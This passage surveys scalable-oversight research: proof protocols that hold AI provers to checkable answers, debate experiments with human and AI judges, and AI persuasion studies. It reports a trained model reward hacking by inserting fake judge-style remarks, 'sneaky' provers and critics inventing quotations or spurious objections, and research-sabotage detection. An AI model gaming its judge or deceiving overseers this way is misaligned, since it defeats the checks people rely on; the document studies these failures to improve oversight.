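When faults are rare, following the rule can take more work than checking everything. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc use the example of an organizer who reviews a conference schedule written by an AI. With ten sessions, the organizer has to check that each session suits its speakers and its room, and that the sessions in each of the 45 possible pairs don't clash over a room or over a speaker. That makes 100 requirements, counting room and speaker clashes separately. If one requirement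 fails, the organizer needs 299 random picks to have a 95% chance of finding it, about three times the work of going through the list once. Picking without repeats would still take 95 checks.

### Computations that survive some wrong answers

Chen and colleagues therefore restrict most of their proofs to robust computations. A computation is $\varepsilon$-robust if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers change. To defend a false result, a prover must falsify more than that fraction of the answers, so checking on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ answers at random will probably reveal a false one. Such a computation also meets the stability requirement of prover–estimator debate, with $\rho$ at most $1/\varepsilon$ if the subclaims are the oracle's answers and none depends on another.

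Chen and colleagues think robustness is natural when the oracle is human judgement, because people make mistakes and a result that a few mistakes can overturn doesn't mean much. They also suggest that redundancy, such as asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer, could make many tasks robust.

Taking a majority vote works for a single question put to many people, but it can backfire when the result depends on many separate questions. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if all 100 clauses are, and one is bad. If one person judges each clause, a cheating prover has to falsify 1 answer in 100. If five people judge each clause, the prover has to falsify three of the five answers about the bad one, which is only 0.6% of the 500 answers. To have the same chance of finding a false answer, the judge then needs 498 random picks instead of 299. Majority votes protect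 the result from scattered mistakes, but the prover can concentrate its false answers on the bad clause.

A computation can also be fragile because its later questions depend on earlier answers. An AI might first ask which country's law governs a contract and then ask 1,000 questions about that law. If the first answer is false, all 1,000 questions will be about the wrong country's law. The definition still counts only one false answer out of 1,001, because the later answers are the ones the oracle would really give to those questions. If the verdict depends on the choice of country, the computation isn't even 0.1%-robust.

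Chen and colleagues leave it to future experiments to determine which realistic oversight tasks are robust. Reviews that combine a lot of evidence on one question seem the best candidates. A search for a single fatal flaw is a poor candidate because one answer decides the result.

### Holding the prover to one set of answers

The sampling rule also assumes that the answers exist before the judge picks among them. But the prover holds the record of answers, which may be too long for the judge to read. If the prover could make up each answer after learning which one the judge wanted, it could answer every sampled question truthfully and still report a false result. Before choosing a sample, the judge therefore has to make the prover commit to one record. The judge then checks that the claimed result follows from that record and compares a random sample of the recorded answers with the oracle's.

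One of Chen and colleagues' protocols does this with a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two inputs that have the same fingerprint. The prover fingerprints each question together with its answer, then fingerprints each pair of fingerprints, and so on until one is left, which it sends to the judge. A million answers take 20 rounds of pairing, so the prover can later prove what any one answer was by sending about 20 fingerprints along with it.

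The prover next gives a short cryptographic proof that the computation produces the claimed result if the recorded answers are right. After receiving this proof, the judge picks $2/\varepsilon$ of the answers at random and puts the same questions to the oracle. If more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the recorded answers are false, the sample misses all the false ones with probability below $1/e^2$, about 14%. Chen and colleagues prove that a cheating prover succeeds at most half the time overall. With $\varepsilon = 1/8$, each run needs 16 oracle queries, and five runs reduce the bound to about 3%.

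The protocol relies on the hash function, so it is sound only against provers with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues also give a version without cryptography, but it requires more computing from the judge. One term in the judge's running time is $\varepsilon \ell D$, where $\ell$ is the number of oracle queries in the computation and $D$ is its depth, the longest chain of steps that depend on one another. With a million queries, a depth of 100 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this term alone is ten million. The judge still asks the oracle very few questions, which is what matters if each question takes a person's time.

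If the oracle is a polynomial of low degree, a single query is enough and the computation needn't be robust. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes the questions and another that encodes the answers. The judge picks a random point and checks that the answer there matches the oracle's. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so even one false answer in the record makes the prover's answers differ from the oracle's almost everywhere.

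Any database of yes-or-no entries can serve as such an oracle after a standard extension, but the random point will almost never be one of the real entries. Someone the judge trusts must calculate the extension's value at that point, which generally requires going through the whole database. People can't serve as this kind of oracle, for the same reason the lawyer couldn't help in the classical proof.

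All of these protocols need the judge to make random choices. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026) studies proofs that a prover writes down once for others to check later. It finds a further limit on public checks that use no randomness, even for robust computations. If a prover can predict which answers a check will look up, it can keep those truthful and lie about the rest.

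### Rewinding the prover

Guan and colleagues hold the prover to one record without cryptography. If the prover is an AI model on a machine that the judge controls, the judge can save the model's state, ask a question, and restore the saved state before asking the next one, so the model has no memory of the earlier question. Barnes and colleagues used restored copies of a debater for a similar purpose, but relied on an opponent to choose the questions.

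Suppose people answered "no" to 700 out of 1,000 questions, and the AI falsely reports that most answers were "yes". The judge asks for the recorded answer to question 412, restores the AI to its state before that request, and asks for the answer to question 87. Each reply can depend only on the question's number, so the AI's replies amount to a fixed table of 1,000 answers. To match the report, most answers in the table must be "yes", which means at least 201 of them must be false. A random sample of 15 answers would miss all the false ones less than 4% of the time.

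To check a table against the report without reading it, the judge can use the algebraic method from the classical proofs. That method failed because of the oracle, but once the table supplies all the oracle's answers, what is left is an ordinary computation. The full protocol has these steps:

1. The AI carries out the computation and records every answer and every intermediate result. It encodes the record with an error-correcting code, so that any two different records differ in many places.
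2. The judge saves the AI's state. By reading a few symbols of the encoded record, and restoring the AI before each one, the judge checks that the record is consistent and ends in the claimed result.
3. The judge picks $(\ln 6)/\varepsilon$ oracle queries at random, rounded up, and recovers each question and its recorded answer from the encoding.
4. The judge puts those questions to the oracle and accepts if every answer matches.

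A cheating prover can get past the consistency check with probability at most 1/12, make the judge recover a wrong entry with probability at most 1/12, and escape the random sample with probability at most 1/6. These add up to the bound of 1/3.

For $\varepsilon = 1\%$, the judge asks the oracle 180 questions in each run. Three runs reduce the error to below 4% and take 540 questions, or nine hours if a person spends a minute on each. A million questions would take more than 16,000 hours at that rate. Apart from logarithmic factors, the judge's computing time depends only on the length of the input and output and on $1/\varepsilon$, not on the length of the computation. The AI's work grows in proportion to the length of the computation.

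Two provers who can't communicate could replace the restored copies, because one can check the other. But the standard way of doing this weakens the guarantee. If the judge asks a rewindable prover 1,000 questions and catches a false claim two times in three, the two-prover version is guaranteed to catch it only one time in 1,500.

The table compares the single-prover protocols. Here $d$ is the number of levels of questions, where the questions on one level may depend on answers from earlier levels.

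| Protocol | Oracle queries in one run | What it requires | Provers it is sound against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without cryptography or rewinding | About $d/\varepsilon$, times logarithmic factors | A robust computation | All |
| Hash function | $2/\varepsilon$ | A robust computation | Those with limited computing power |
| Low-degree oracle | 1 | An oracle that is a polynomial | Those with limited computing power |
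| Rewinding | About $1.8/\varepsilon$ | A robust computation | All that the judge can fully restore |

### The test with handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tested rewinding on a task adapted from Irving and colleagues' experiment with pictures of digits. The oracle was a small classifier that predicts a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right on 59.4% of random six-pixel views. Each computation ran the classifier on many views of one picture and reported whether most of them supported a given digit. The number of views ranged from $2^8$ (256) to $2^{26}$ (about 67 million).

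The judge's median number of oracle queries was between 74 and 80 at every size, and most often 76. It stayed almost constant because the robustness barely changed. For a typical picture in the test, about 81% of the views supported the right digit, so a cheating prover would have had to change about 31% of the answers to overturn the majority. The researchers wanted a cheating prover to succeed less than once in a trillion runs, which takes about 76 picks under the sampling rule.

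Making fewer oracle queries didn't always save the judge time. Up to about seven million views, running the computation directly would have been faster. At 67 million views, the judge took 1.9 milliseconds, about an eighth of the time for direct evaluation, while the prover took nearly 60 times as long as direct evaluation. The comparison puts the protocol at a disadvantage because each oracle query was a lookup in a table of precomputed answers. If each query had needed a person or a large model, the protocol would have started to save the judge time at a much smaller size.

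The test shows that the protocol runs and that the number of oracle queries matches the theory. The judge's computing time grows with the square root of the record's length, which is faster than in the theorem, because the program uses a different encoding. The test provides little evidence about difficult oversight tasks. As Guan and colleagues point out, a judge could have estimated the majority without a prover by looking at about as many random views as the protocol queries. The protocol is needed when a computation does more with the answers than count them, or chooses later questions based on earlier answers, and the test computations did neither. The researchers also chose 50 pictures whose smallest computations were at least 1/8-robust, so the results don't show how often robustness occurs.

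A general computation would also require preprocessing, in which the judge reads the full description of the computation and stores a summary of it. This takes about as long as running the computation once, not counting the oracle queries. It makes sense if the judge will check the same procedure on thousands of inputs, but it saves no computing on a single input. The test avoided this step because its computations consisted of identical blocks.

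The guarantee also depends on the judge restoring all of the AI's memory. If the AI can write to a file or send a message to another system, it can keep a record of earlier questions and adapt its answers. An agent that works with files and online tools can store information in many places, and the judge would have to restore all of them. A customer who uses a model over the internet has to trust the provider to do this. Guan and colleagues also don't count the work of saving and restoring, although each restoration of a real model means copying its state.

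All these protocols also assume that the judge knows exactly which procedure the AI was supposed to follow and lacks only the resources to carry it out. Chen and colleagues leave open what a judge can do when nobody can write the procedure down.

### A judge who makes mistakes

In these protocols, a person's answer is correct by definition and a program does the checking. Zhang and colleagues instead make the person the checker and allow for mistakes. The AI makes a claim, and the person questions it for a limited number of rounds. The person rejects the claim if any check fails or the rounds run out.

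For each check, $q$ is the highest probability that a false claim passes if the person carries out the check correctly, and $c$ is the lowest probability that the person does so. A false claim therefore fails with probability at least $c(1-q)$, and it passes with probability at most

$$\bar q = 1 - c(1-q).$$

This allows for the worst case, in which every mistake lets a false claim through. For a random check of the conference schedule, $q$ is 0.99. If the organizer carries out 90% of checks correctly, $\bar q$ is 0.991.

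The person keeps a score that starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies it by $1/\bar q$, and a failed check sets it to zero. The person accepts the claim when the score reaches $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the highest tolerable probability of accepting a false claim. For $\delta = 5\%$, the threshold is 20.

If the claim is false, the expected score after another check is never higher than the current score. The score starts at 1, so its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1/20, because otherwise its average would exceed 1. This holds however the AI adapts its answers, and the person can stop as soon as the score reaches 20.

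The 5% bound applies to one review of one fixed claim. If the AI revises a rejected schedule and resubmits it, the new review has its own 5% bound. If the AI submits twenty false schedules, each with a 5% chance of acceptance, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The score also isn't the probability that the claim is true. If 95% of the schedules an AI submits have conflicts, up to about half of those that pass could have conflicts too.

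Follow-up questions don't count towards the score unless someone can show that they have a known chance of exposing an error. The person may still ask them as long as a fixed share of the checks remains random. If execution is correct 90% of the time, the organizer needs 332 passed checks when every check is random, but 1,663 when only a fifth are.

### Why more checks reject more true claims

Each additional check gives the person another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. The AI can also fail to supply the right evidence. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the AI responds adequately with probability at least $a$ in each round, a true claim passes $n$ checks with probability at least $(ac)^n$. The review therefore needs enough checks to meet the limit on false acceptance, but few enough to meet the limit on false rejection.

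In one numerical example, a false claim passes a correctly executed check at most 20% of the time, and the person carries out the first check correctly 98.5% of the time and each later one slightly less often. Reviews of 2 to 11 checks then keep the chance of accepting a false claim below 10% and the chance of rejecting a true one below 20%.

For the conference schedule, no length works if the organizer is right only 90% of the time. The guaranteed probability of passing 332 checks is less than one in a quadrillion. The real probability might be higher, because some mistakes do no harm, but the model doesn't guarantee that. Guaranteeing that 80% of good schedules pass would require the organizer to make no more than about one mistake in 1,300 checks, even if the AI's answers were perfect.

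Reading the whole list is better here. Suppose the organizer carries out 99.9% of checks correctly. By checking all 100 requirements once, the organizer would accept a bad schedule at most 0.1% of the time and a good one at least 90% of the time. The random review would take 299 checks and give weaker guarantees, accepting a bad schedule at most 5% of the time and a good one at least 74% of the time.

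### One exact check against five small ones

Random checks work better when each one has a good chance of exposing an error. Zhang and colleagues use the example of a claim that a matrix $C$ is the product of $A$ and $B$. Rusins Freivalds found a quick test for this in 1977. The judge picks a random vector $t$ of zeros and ones and compares $A(Bt)$ with $Ct$, which avoids multiplying $A$ by $B$.

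For example, take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad AB = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\4&3\end{pmatrix},$$

and suppose the AI claims that the product has a 5 in place of the 3. With $t = (1,0)$, both sides give $(2,4)$ and the false claim passes. With $t = (0,1)$, they give $(1,3)$ and $(1,5)$, which exposes the error. Of the four possible vectors, two expose it. For matrices of any size, at least half the vectors expose a false product, so $q = 1/2$.

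Zhang and colleagues compare five such checks with one direct multiplication of two 20-by-20 matrices. Both reviews are limited to the same total human effort. The targets are a false acceptance rate of at most 5% and a true acceptance rate of at least 90%.

| Review | Highest probability of accepting a false product | Lowest probability of accepting a true one | Meets both targets |
|---|---|---|---|
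| One direct multiplication | 0.062 | 0.938 | No |
| Five random checks | 0.033 | 0.911 | Yes |

Direct multiplication is exact, so the person can accept a false product only by making a mistake. In the model, the probability of a mistake is 6.2%, and there is no second check to catch it. Each random check misses about half of all false products, but five in a row miss only about 3%. Four checks would be too few to meet the first target, and six would be too many to meet the second.

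The comparison depends on numbers that Zhang and colleagues assumed. They gave direct multiplication a "cognitive load" of 0.20 and each random check a load between 0.010 and 0.014, and they chose the formula that turns load, effort and expertise into a probability of error. If the load of direct multiplication were 0.10, it would accept a false product at most 3.4% of the time and a true one at least 96.6% of the time. It would then meet both targets and accept true products more often than the five checks do. The amount of arithmetic doesn't settle which method is better either, since the five checks take 11,700 additions and multiplications and the direct method takes 15,600. The gap would be wider for matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, at about 30 million against two billion.

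Nobody has measured these error rates in people. A measured average wouldn't be enough, because $c$ has to hold after every possible conversation. An AI could give accurate answers in a form so hard to check that a person who usually compares two entries correctly might fail.

Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which one language model defended an answer and a weaker one questioned it. The questioning model didn't follow the scoring rule and no people took part, so the simulations don't test the theorems or the assumed human error rates. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct first answers without a change and 15% of the wrong ones. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer, Haiku accepted it in 6% of runs, or 9% when they also told Sonnet that its questioner was a smaller model.

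The same pair did much worse on 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Haiku accepted 32% of the wrong first answers and only 25% of the right ones, so its approval was no sign that an answer was correct. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check the difficult claims and questioned only the parts it partly understood. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on the same questions. Gemini accepted 73% of GPT's right answers, but also 37% of its wrong ones.

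## Experiments with human and AI judges

Experiments have to measure the judge's reliability, which the proofs take as given. Researchers ask questions with known answers and put the judge at a disadvantage. They may hide a picture or text that the debaters can see, or choose a judge with less skill or knowledge than the debaters. They then compare the judge's accuracy after a debate with accuracy after a consultancy or without help.

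### Hidden pictures and hidden texts

Irving and colleagues published a debate experiment alongside their proofs in 2018. The judge was a small classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% with random pixels to 88.9% when two debaters claimed different digits and took turns revealing pixels. The debaters couldn't lie about a pixel, so the judge's only handicap was not seeing the rest of the image. A single helper who chose informative pixels might also have raised accuracy, so the comparison with random pixels doesn't show how much of the gain came from having an opponent.

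In 2020, William Saunders and colleagues at Ought, a research organisation, tested whether people can judge one step of an argument on its own. Each participant saw a single step from an argument for a claim about a film review, without the review or the other steps. Participants exposed some false claims by rejecting an implausible step. But they disagreed about individual steps so often that the researchers called the method brittle, even for arguments with only a few steps.

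Later experiments with people often used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. The debaters had the passage, and the judge saw only what they quoted. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer. A year later, Julian Michael and colleagues let skilled human debaters argue for longer. Judges were right 84% of the time after these debates and 74% after a consultancy, in which a lone expert defended a wrong answer half the time. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, debate was ineffective when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

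Akbir Khan and colleagues got better results with AI debaters in 2024. People who judged the debates were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Weaker AI judges reached 76%, compared with 48%. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, whereas stronger consultants made the judge less accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) explains that judges became less accurate because they agreed more often with a stronger consultant.

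The judge may have caused part of this contrast. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that the AI judge had accepted the lone consultant's answer about 90% of the time. A judge who accepts 90% of answers, whether or not they are true, is right only half the time if the consultant defends a wrong answer in half the cases ($0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$). If the consultant chose its own answer and was right 80% of the time, the same judge would be right 74% of the time. Debate can therefore look much better than consultancy just because the researchers made the consultant defend wrong answers so often.

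Michael and others repeated the experiment with a judge they had trained to give calibrated probabilities. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate after the debaters had trained. A difference that large would arise by chance less than one time in a million. Michael said that debate was the only method in which a stronger AI speaker significantly improved the judge's accuracy.

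### Judges who can see the whole question

A judge who could read the passage would need much less help with QuALITY. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic, where a weak AI judge saw the same question as the debaters. Debate still beat consultancy when the researchers assigned the consultant an answer to argue for. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that, without hidden information, debate didn't significantly beat asking the weak judge directly.

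In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps. They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from examples and applies it to a new grid. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it, either alone as a consultant or in a debate, where the same model also played a critic that could agree or disagree. A weaker model saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and judged whether the solution was right. The speakers had no assigned sides, so the consultant didn't have to defend answers that the model would have rejected.

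The table shows how much adding a critic to a consultancy changed the judge's macro-F1. This score averages how well the judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge who approves everything scores badly. The last column comes from a review of transcripts in which the judge reached the correct verdict.

| Debater and judge | Task | Problems the judge could solve alone | Change in score with a critic (points) | Correct verdicts where the judge did its own checking, without and with a critic |
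|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65% | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 13% | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 29% | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59% | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 52% | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

The last two changes are small enough to be noise. The first shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers used a simpler prompt, but remained statistically significant. Where the critic helped, the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected correct ones about as often as before. On the programming problems, adding a second independent consultant didn't close the gap, which suggests that the criticism mattered more than the extra computing.

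A judge doesn't have to be good at solving the problems to benefit from a critic. Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight and gained 14 points, while gpt-oss-20B solved more than half of its programming problems and gained almost nothing. Elasky and colleagues conclude that the critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and that the judge has to check what the critic says. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less itself once a critic had spoken. Neither condition was met in either pair, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

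Longer debates brought no further gain. In the three pairs where the critic helped, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases as judges who saw the full debate.

Research is harder to judge than a program, which either passes its tests or fails them. Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate helps an AI judge recognise subtly sabotaged research code in the research note *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*. They found little to no benefit over a lone judge. Having many agents each look for one specific kind of sabotage did somewhat better, but that difference was within the noise too. The work is still in progress, so a modest benefit from debate remains possible.

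### Training against a weaker judge

A judge's mistakes matter more when an AI trains on the judge's verdicts, because the AI can learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly accepts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) measured this on competition-style mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems alone. It didn't have the reference answers, which the researchers used to measure accuracy.

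Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert remarks that seemed to come from the judge or a critic. When training was 30% complete, it did this about 90% of the time. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticise solutions. Accuracy rose more slowly but then stayed close to its peak. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one. A model that trained on the reference answers reached 77.3%, so adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two extra points, because people who lack reference answers can't tell when to stop training.

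They also tested a weakened judge, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off and its response limited to fewer than 50 words. Its accuracy fell least when the solver could reply to the critic, more with a critic alone, and most with neither. With the reply, the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the normal judge with a critic. In preliminary tests with the normal judge, the reply had made no difference. Extra argument can therefore make up for some of the checking that a judge cannot do.

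However, the arguments in those runs were often poor. The critic invented quotations from the solution, and the solver answered with accusations in capital letters. Even with the normal judge, the critic won almost every debate by writing at great length, until the researchers limited it to 150 words. In a separate test, the critic easily learned to classify solutions as right or wrong, but made slow progress when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. A critic that can detect an error may therefore still fail to convince the judge of it. Kenton and colleagues also discuss a concurrent experiment by Wells and others, in which training raised the solver's accuracy but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

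Arcadia Alignment, which studies debate as a training method, used a less expensive substitute for training. For each problem, its researchers generated 50 solutions and 50 critiques of every solution, then selected the ones that scored best with a weak judge. On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made the answers less accurate, because the judge favoured some convincing wrong ones. Adding a critic removed this effect. Selecting the most effective critiques instead of ordinary ones made no measurable difference. The main experiments covered only 28 questions, and the judge gave its verdict without written reasoning, so small benefits could have gone unnoticed.

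Another approach is to train an AI to write solutions that are easier to check. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues trained a small verifier on school mathematics problems, together with a helpful prover and a "sneaky" one that tried to get wrong solutions accepted. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that this also made solutions easier for people with limited time to check. This benefit applied to the helpful prover's solutions, but people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's as training went on, so the same training can produce errors that are harder to notice.

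*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes separating finding an answer from making it checkable. A fixed solver finds the answer, and a translator rewrites the solution without changing the answer. The rewritten solution is meant to give some verifier completeness and soundness without the usual small probability of error.

### People judging unfamiliar science

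In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people across five experimental conditions. The questions covered ten little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). In the basic debate condition, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the judges began with a false belief about the general subject.

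Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 of 92 judges) to 57.6% (53 of 92) after a debate. A change that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. After a consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% (41 of 80 judges) to 48.8% (39 of 80).

Debate corrected more judges than it misled, but the judges' final score was 57.6%, only slightly better than a coin toss. With 92 judges, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 67%, which includes 50%. The nine-point difference between the final scores for debate and consultancy could also be due to chance. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve.

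Repetition quickly reduces the probability of error in the proofs, but with human judges it would take many people. If each judge were right 57.6% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would need about 115 judges to be right 95% of the time. Carro and colleagues combined the answers of small groups and gave more weight to confident judges. With this method, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards didn't improve their answers.

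A judge who may leave some questions undecided can be right more often about the rest. About 28% of the judges who had read a debate rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, and 75% of those judges were right.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a smaller effect for factual claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people often hold strong beliefs. Debate raised accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. With debate, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

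In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although that fall could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%. The larger models already answered most questions correctly without debate, so debate could add little and might still lead them to wrong answers.

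Panels of AI judges didn't reliably correct one another either. Carro and colleagues gave some judges true background beliefs and others false ones, then let them discuss each debate. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, 16.5% of outvoted judges with true beliefs gave up the right answer, while only 8.6% of those with false beliefs adopted it. In panels of different models, 11.1% of the first group gave up the right answer and 27.8% of the second adopted it. Seven copies of one model are therefore a poor substitute for the independent judges that repetition requires.

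### When a judge cannot check what an AI says

A judge who cannot check a claim may have to rely on how convincing it sounds. In *This House Debates AI*, the older model Llama 3.1 405B was about level with experienced human debaters, winning 51.2% of 100 debates. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in four experiments with 6,923 people that newer systems are more persuasive than the best human debaters in text conversations.

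In one experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI systems shifted opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1). The debaters included four world champions. They had helped choose the issues, and the researchers paid them to prepare.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the human debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When limited to human speed and length, the AI did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

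Without those limits, the AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 under the limits. The typical conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes, so a person facing 37 claims would have about 23 seconds for each, including the time to read it and reply. People couldn't generally tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

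In Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026), the psychologist Tom Stafford argues that if AI persuades people by giving them more facts, that is good news for human reasonableness, and that reality limits what anyone can be persuaded of. This would reassure a judge if false claims persuaded people less than true ones. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

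These experiments measured opinions about policy, which have no answer key, and nobody argued against the AI. They resemble consultancy more than debate, so they don't show how accurate a judge would be with an opponent present. An opponent could make a large difference by pointing to the one false claim among 37, because a judge with time for five random checks would find it only 14% of the time. Limiting message length also helps, because it leaves the judge fewer claims to check.

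The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. This decline does little to protect a judge who has to decide right after the conversation.

### Limited access and limited computation

Hiding a text from judges limits what they can see but not how well they can reason. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* counts this as a strength, because it makes the judges' disadvantage easy to define. Using a weaker AI as the judge can capture differences in reasoning as well as in information, but the weaker AI may follow the arguments so poorly that its verdicts are mostly noise.

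The two designs test different theorems. QuALITY questions become much easier once the judge has the passage, so success with a hidden passage is no evidence that debate lets a judge settle problems in PSPACE. That success and the pixel experiment bear more directly on debate query complexity, the number of bits the judge has to read. In both experiments, the debaters have to show genuine evidence, as the query complexity theorem assumes.

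| Experiment | What the judge lacks | Theory it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden pixels or passages | Access to the input | Debate query complexity |
| One step of an argument per person | The rest of the argument | Cross-examination, which needs a correct verdict on a single step |
| Visible programs and puzzles | Skill at solving and checking | The power of a proposal and one reply |
| Solutions written to be checkable | Skill, and time for human judges | Proofs in one message, as in NP and MA |
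| Unfamiliar science | Knowledge | The assumption that the judge makes no mistakes |

With programs, a critic can give an input on which the proposed solution fails, and the judge can check this certificate by working through the program on that input. Elasky and colleagues found that one criticism was as useful as a full debate, which fits this pattern. In theory, each further move lets the judge settle harder questions, but these tasks may not have needed more than one criticism. The runs with a weakened judge are better evidence for longer debates, because the solver's reply did help there. Even so, the reply made up for a weakness that the researchers had imposed, and the normal judge did not need it.

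Many of the science questions concern matters of record, such as whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight. A person with a reliable reference work could probably answer them quickly, so these judges lacked information more than computing power. Unlike readers of verified quotations, they also could not confirm the facts that the debaters cited. The theorems assume that the judge can settle the last disputed point, but a final accuracy of 57.6% suggests that many of these judges could not.

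None of these experiments is a good test of obfuscated arguments. The debaters in the science experiment had 300 words each, and the critic in the mathematics training had at most 150, which is too few for arguments as long as those in the 2020 physics debates. A judge who does well with short exchanges might still be misled by a long argument whose flaw nobody can find.

Most of these designs also give every judge the same amount of time. The experiments that cut an AI judge's reasoning or slowed down an AI persuader compared only two settings. Setting a check budget requires knowing how accuracy changes as the judge gets more time or more checks, and two settings are too few to show that.

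## Disputes with autonomous systems that must be settled in seconds

In a live conflict, people and autonomous systems, or several such systems, must settle a dispute while events continue. For example, two cars approaching the same junction keep moving while someone checks the traffic rules. The judge's check budget, the number of checks that can be done before a decision is due, may then be very small, and even a check that takes a computer almost no work may use it up.

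### A game about right of way

Raymond and colleagues tested their rulebook dialogues in a computer game called Busy Barracks. The player steers a military official across a grid towards a marked square, among eight software agents with their own destinations. When two paths conflict, the rules determine who has right of way and who must change course. The player has a sheet of rules, can see each agent's path and properties, such as its rank, and must use these to work out whether to go ahead or give way.

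The player starts with 50 units of fuel, and the score is the fuel left at the end. The player loses one unit for each move or turn spent waiting, and five for a collision. After the first move, the player also loses one unit for every ten seconds on the clock. Ignoring detours, ten seconds of thought is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of a collision by at least 20 percentage points.

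The 35 players were students and staff at the researchers' university. Eleven had a rulebook with two rules about two properties, twelve had four rules about four properties, and twelve had nine rules about six. The map and the agents' behaviour were the same in each version, and exactly four of the eight agents always had priority over the player. Everyone played one round with hints and one without, and the researchers alternated which came first. To produce a hint, the program ran the dialogue between player and agent in the background, then displayed the argument that won and one that lost.

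Hints helped most with nine rules. The table gives the probability of seeing at least as large a difference between two groups if hints had helped both equally.

| Groups compared | Gain in score | Fewer collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Nine rules against two | 0.0004 | 0.002 |
| Nine rules against four | 0.015 | 0.008 |
| Four rules against two | 0.147 | 0.346 |

The evidence on time was weaker. A test of all three groups together found no significant difference, although hints saved more time with nine rules than with two (p = 0.04).

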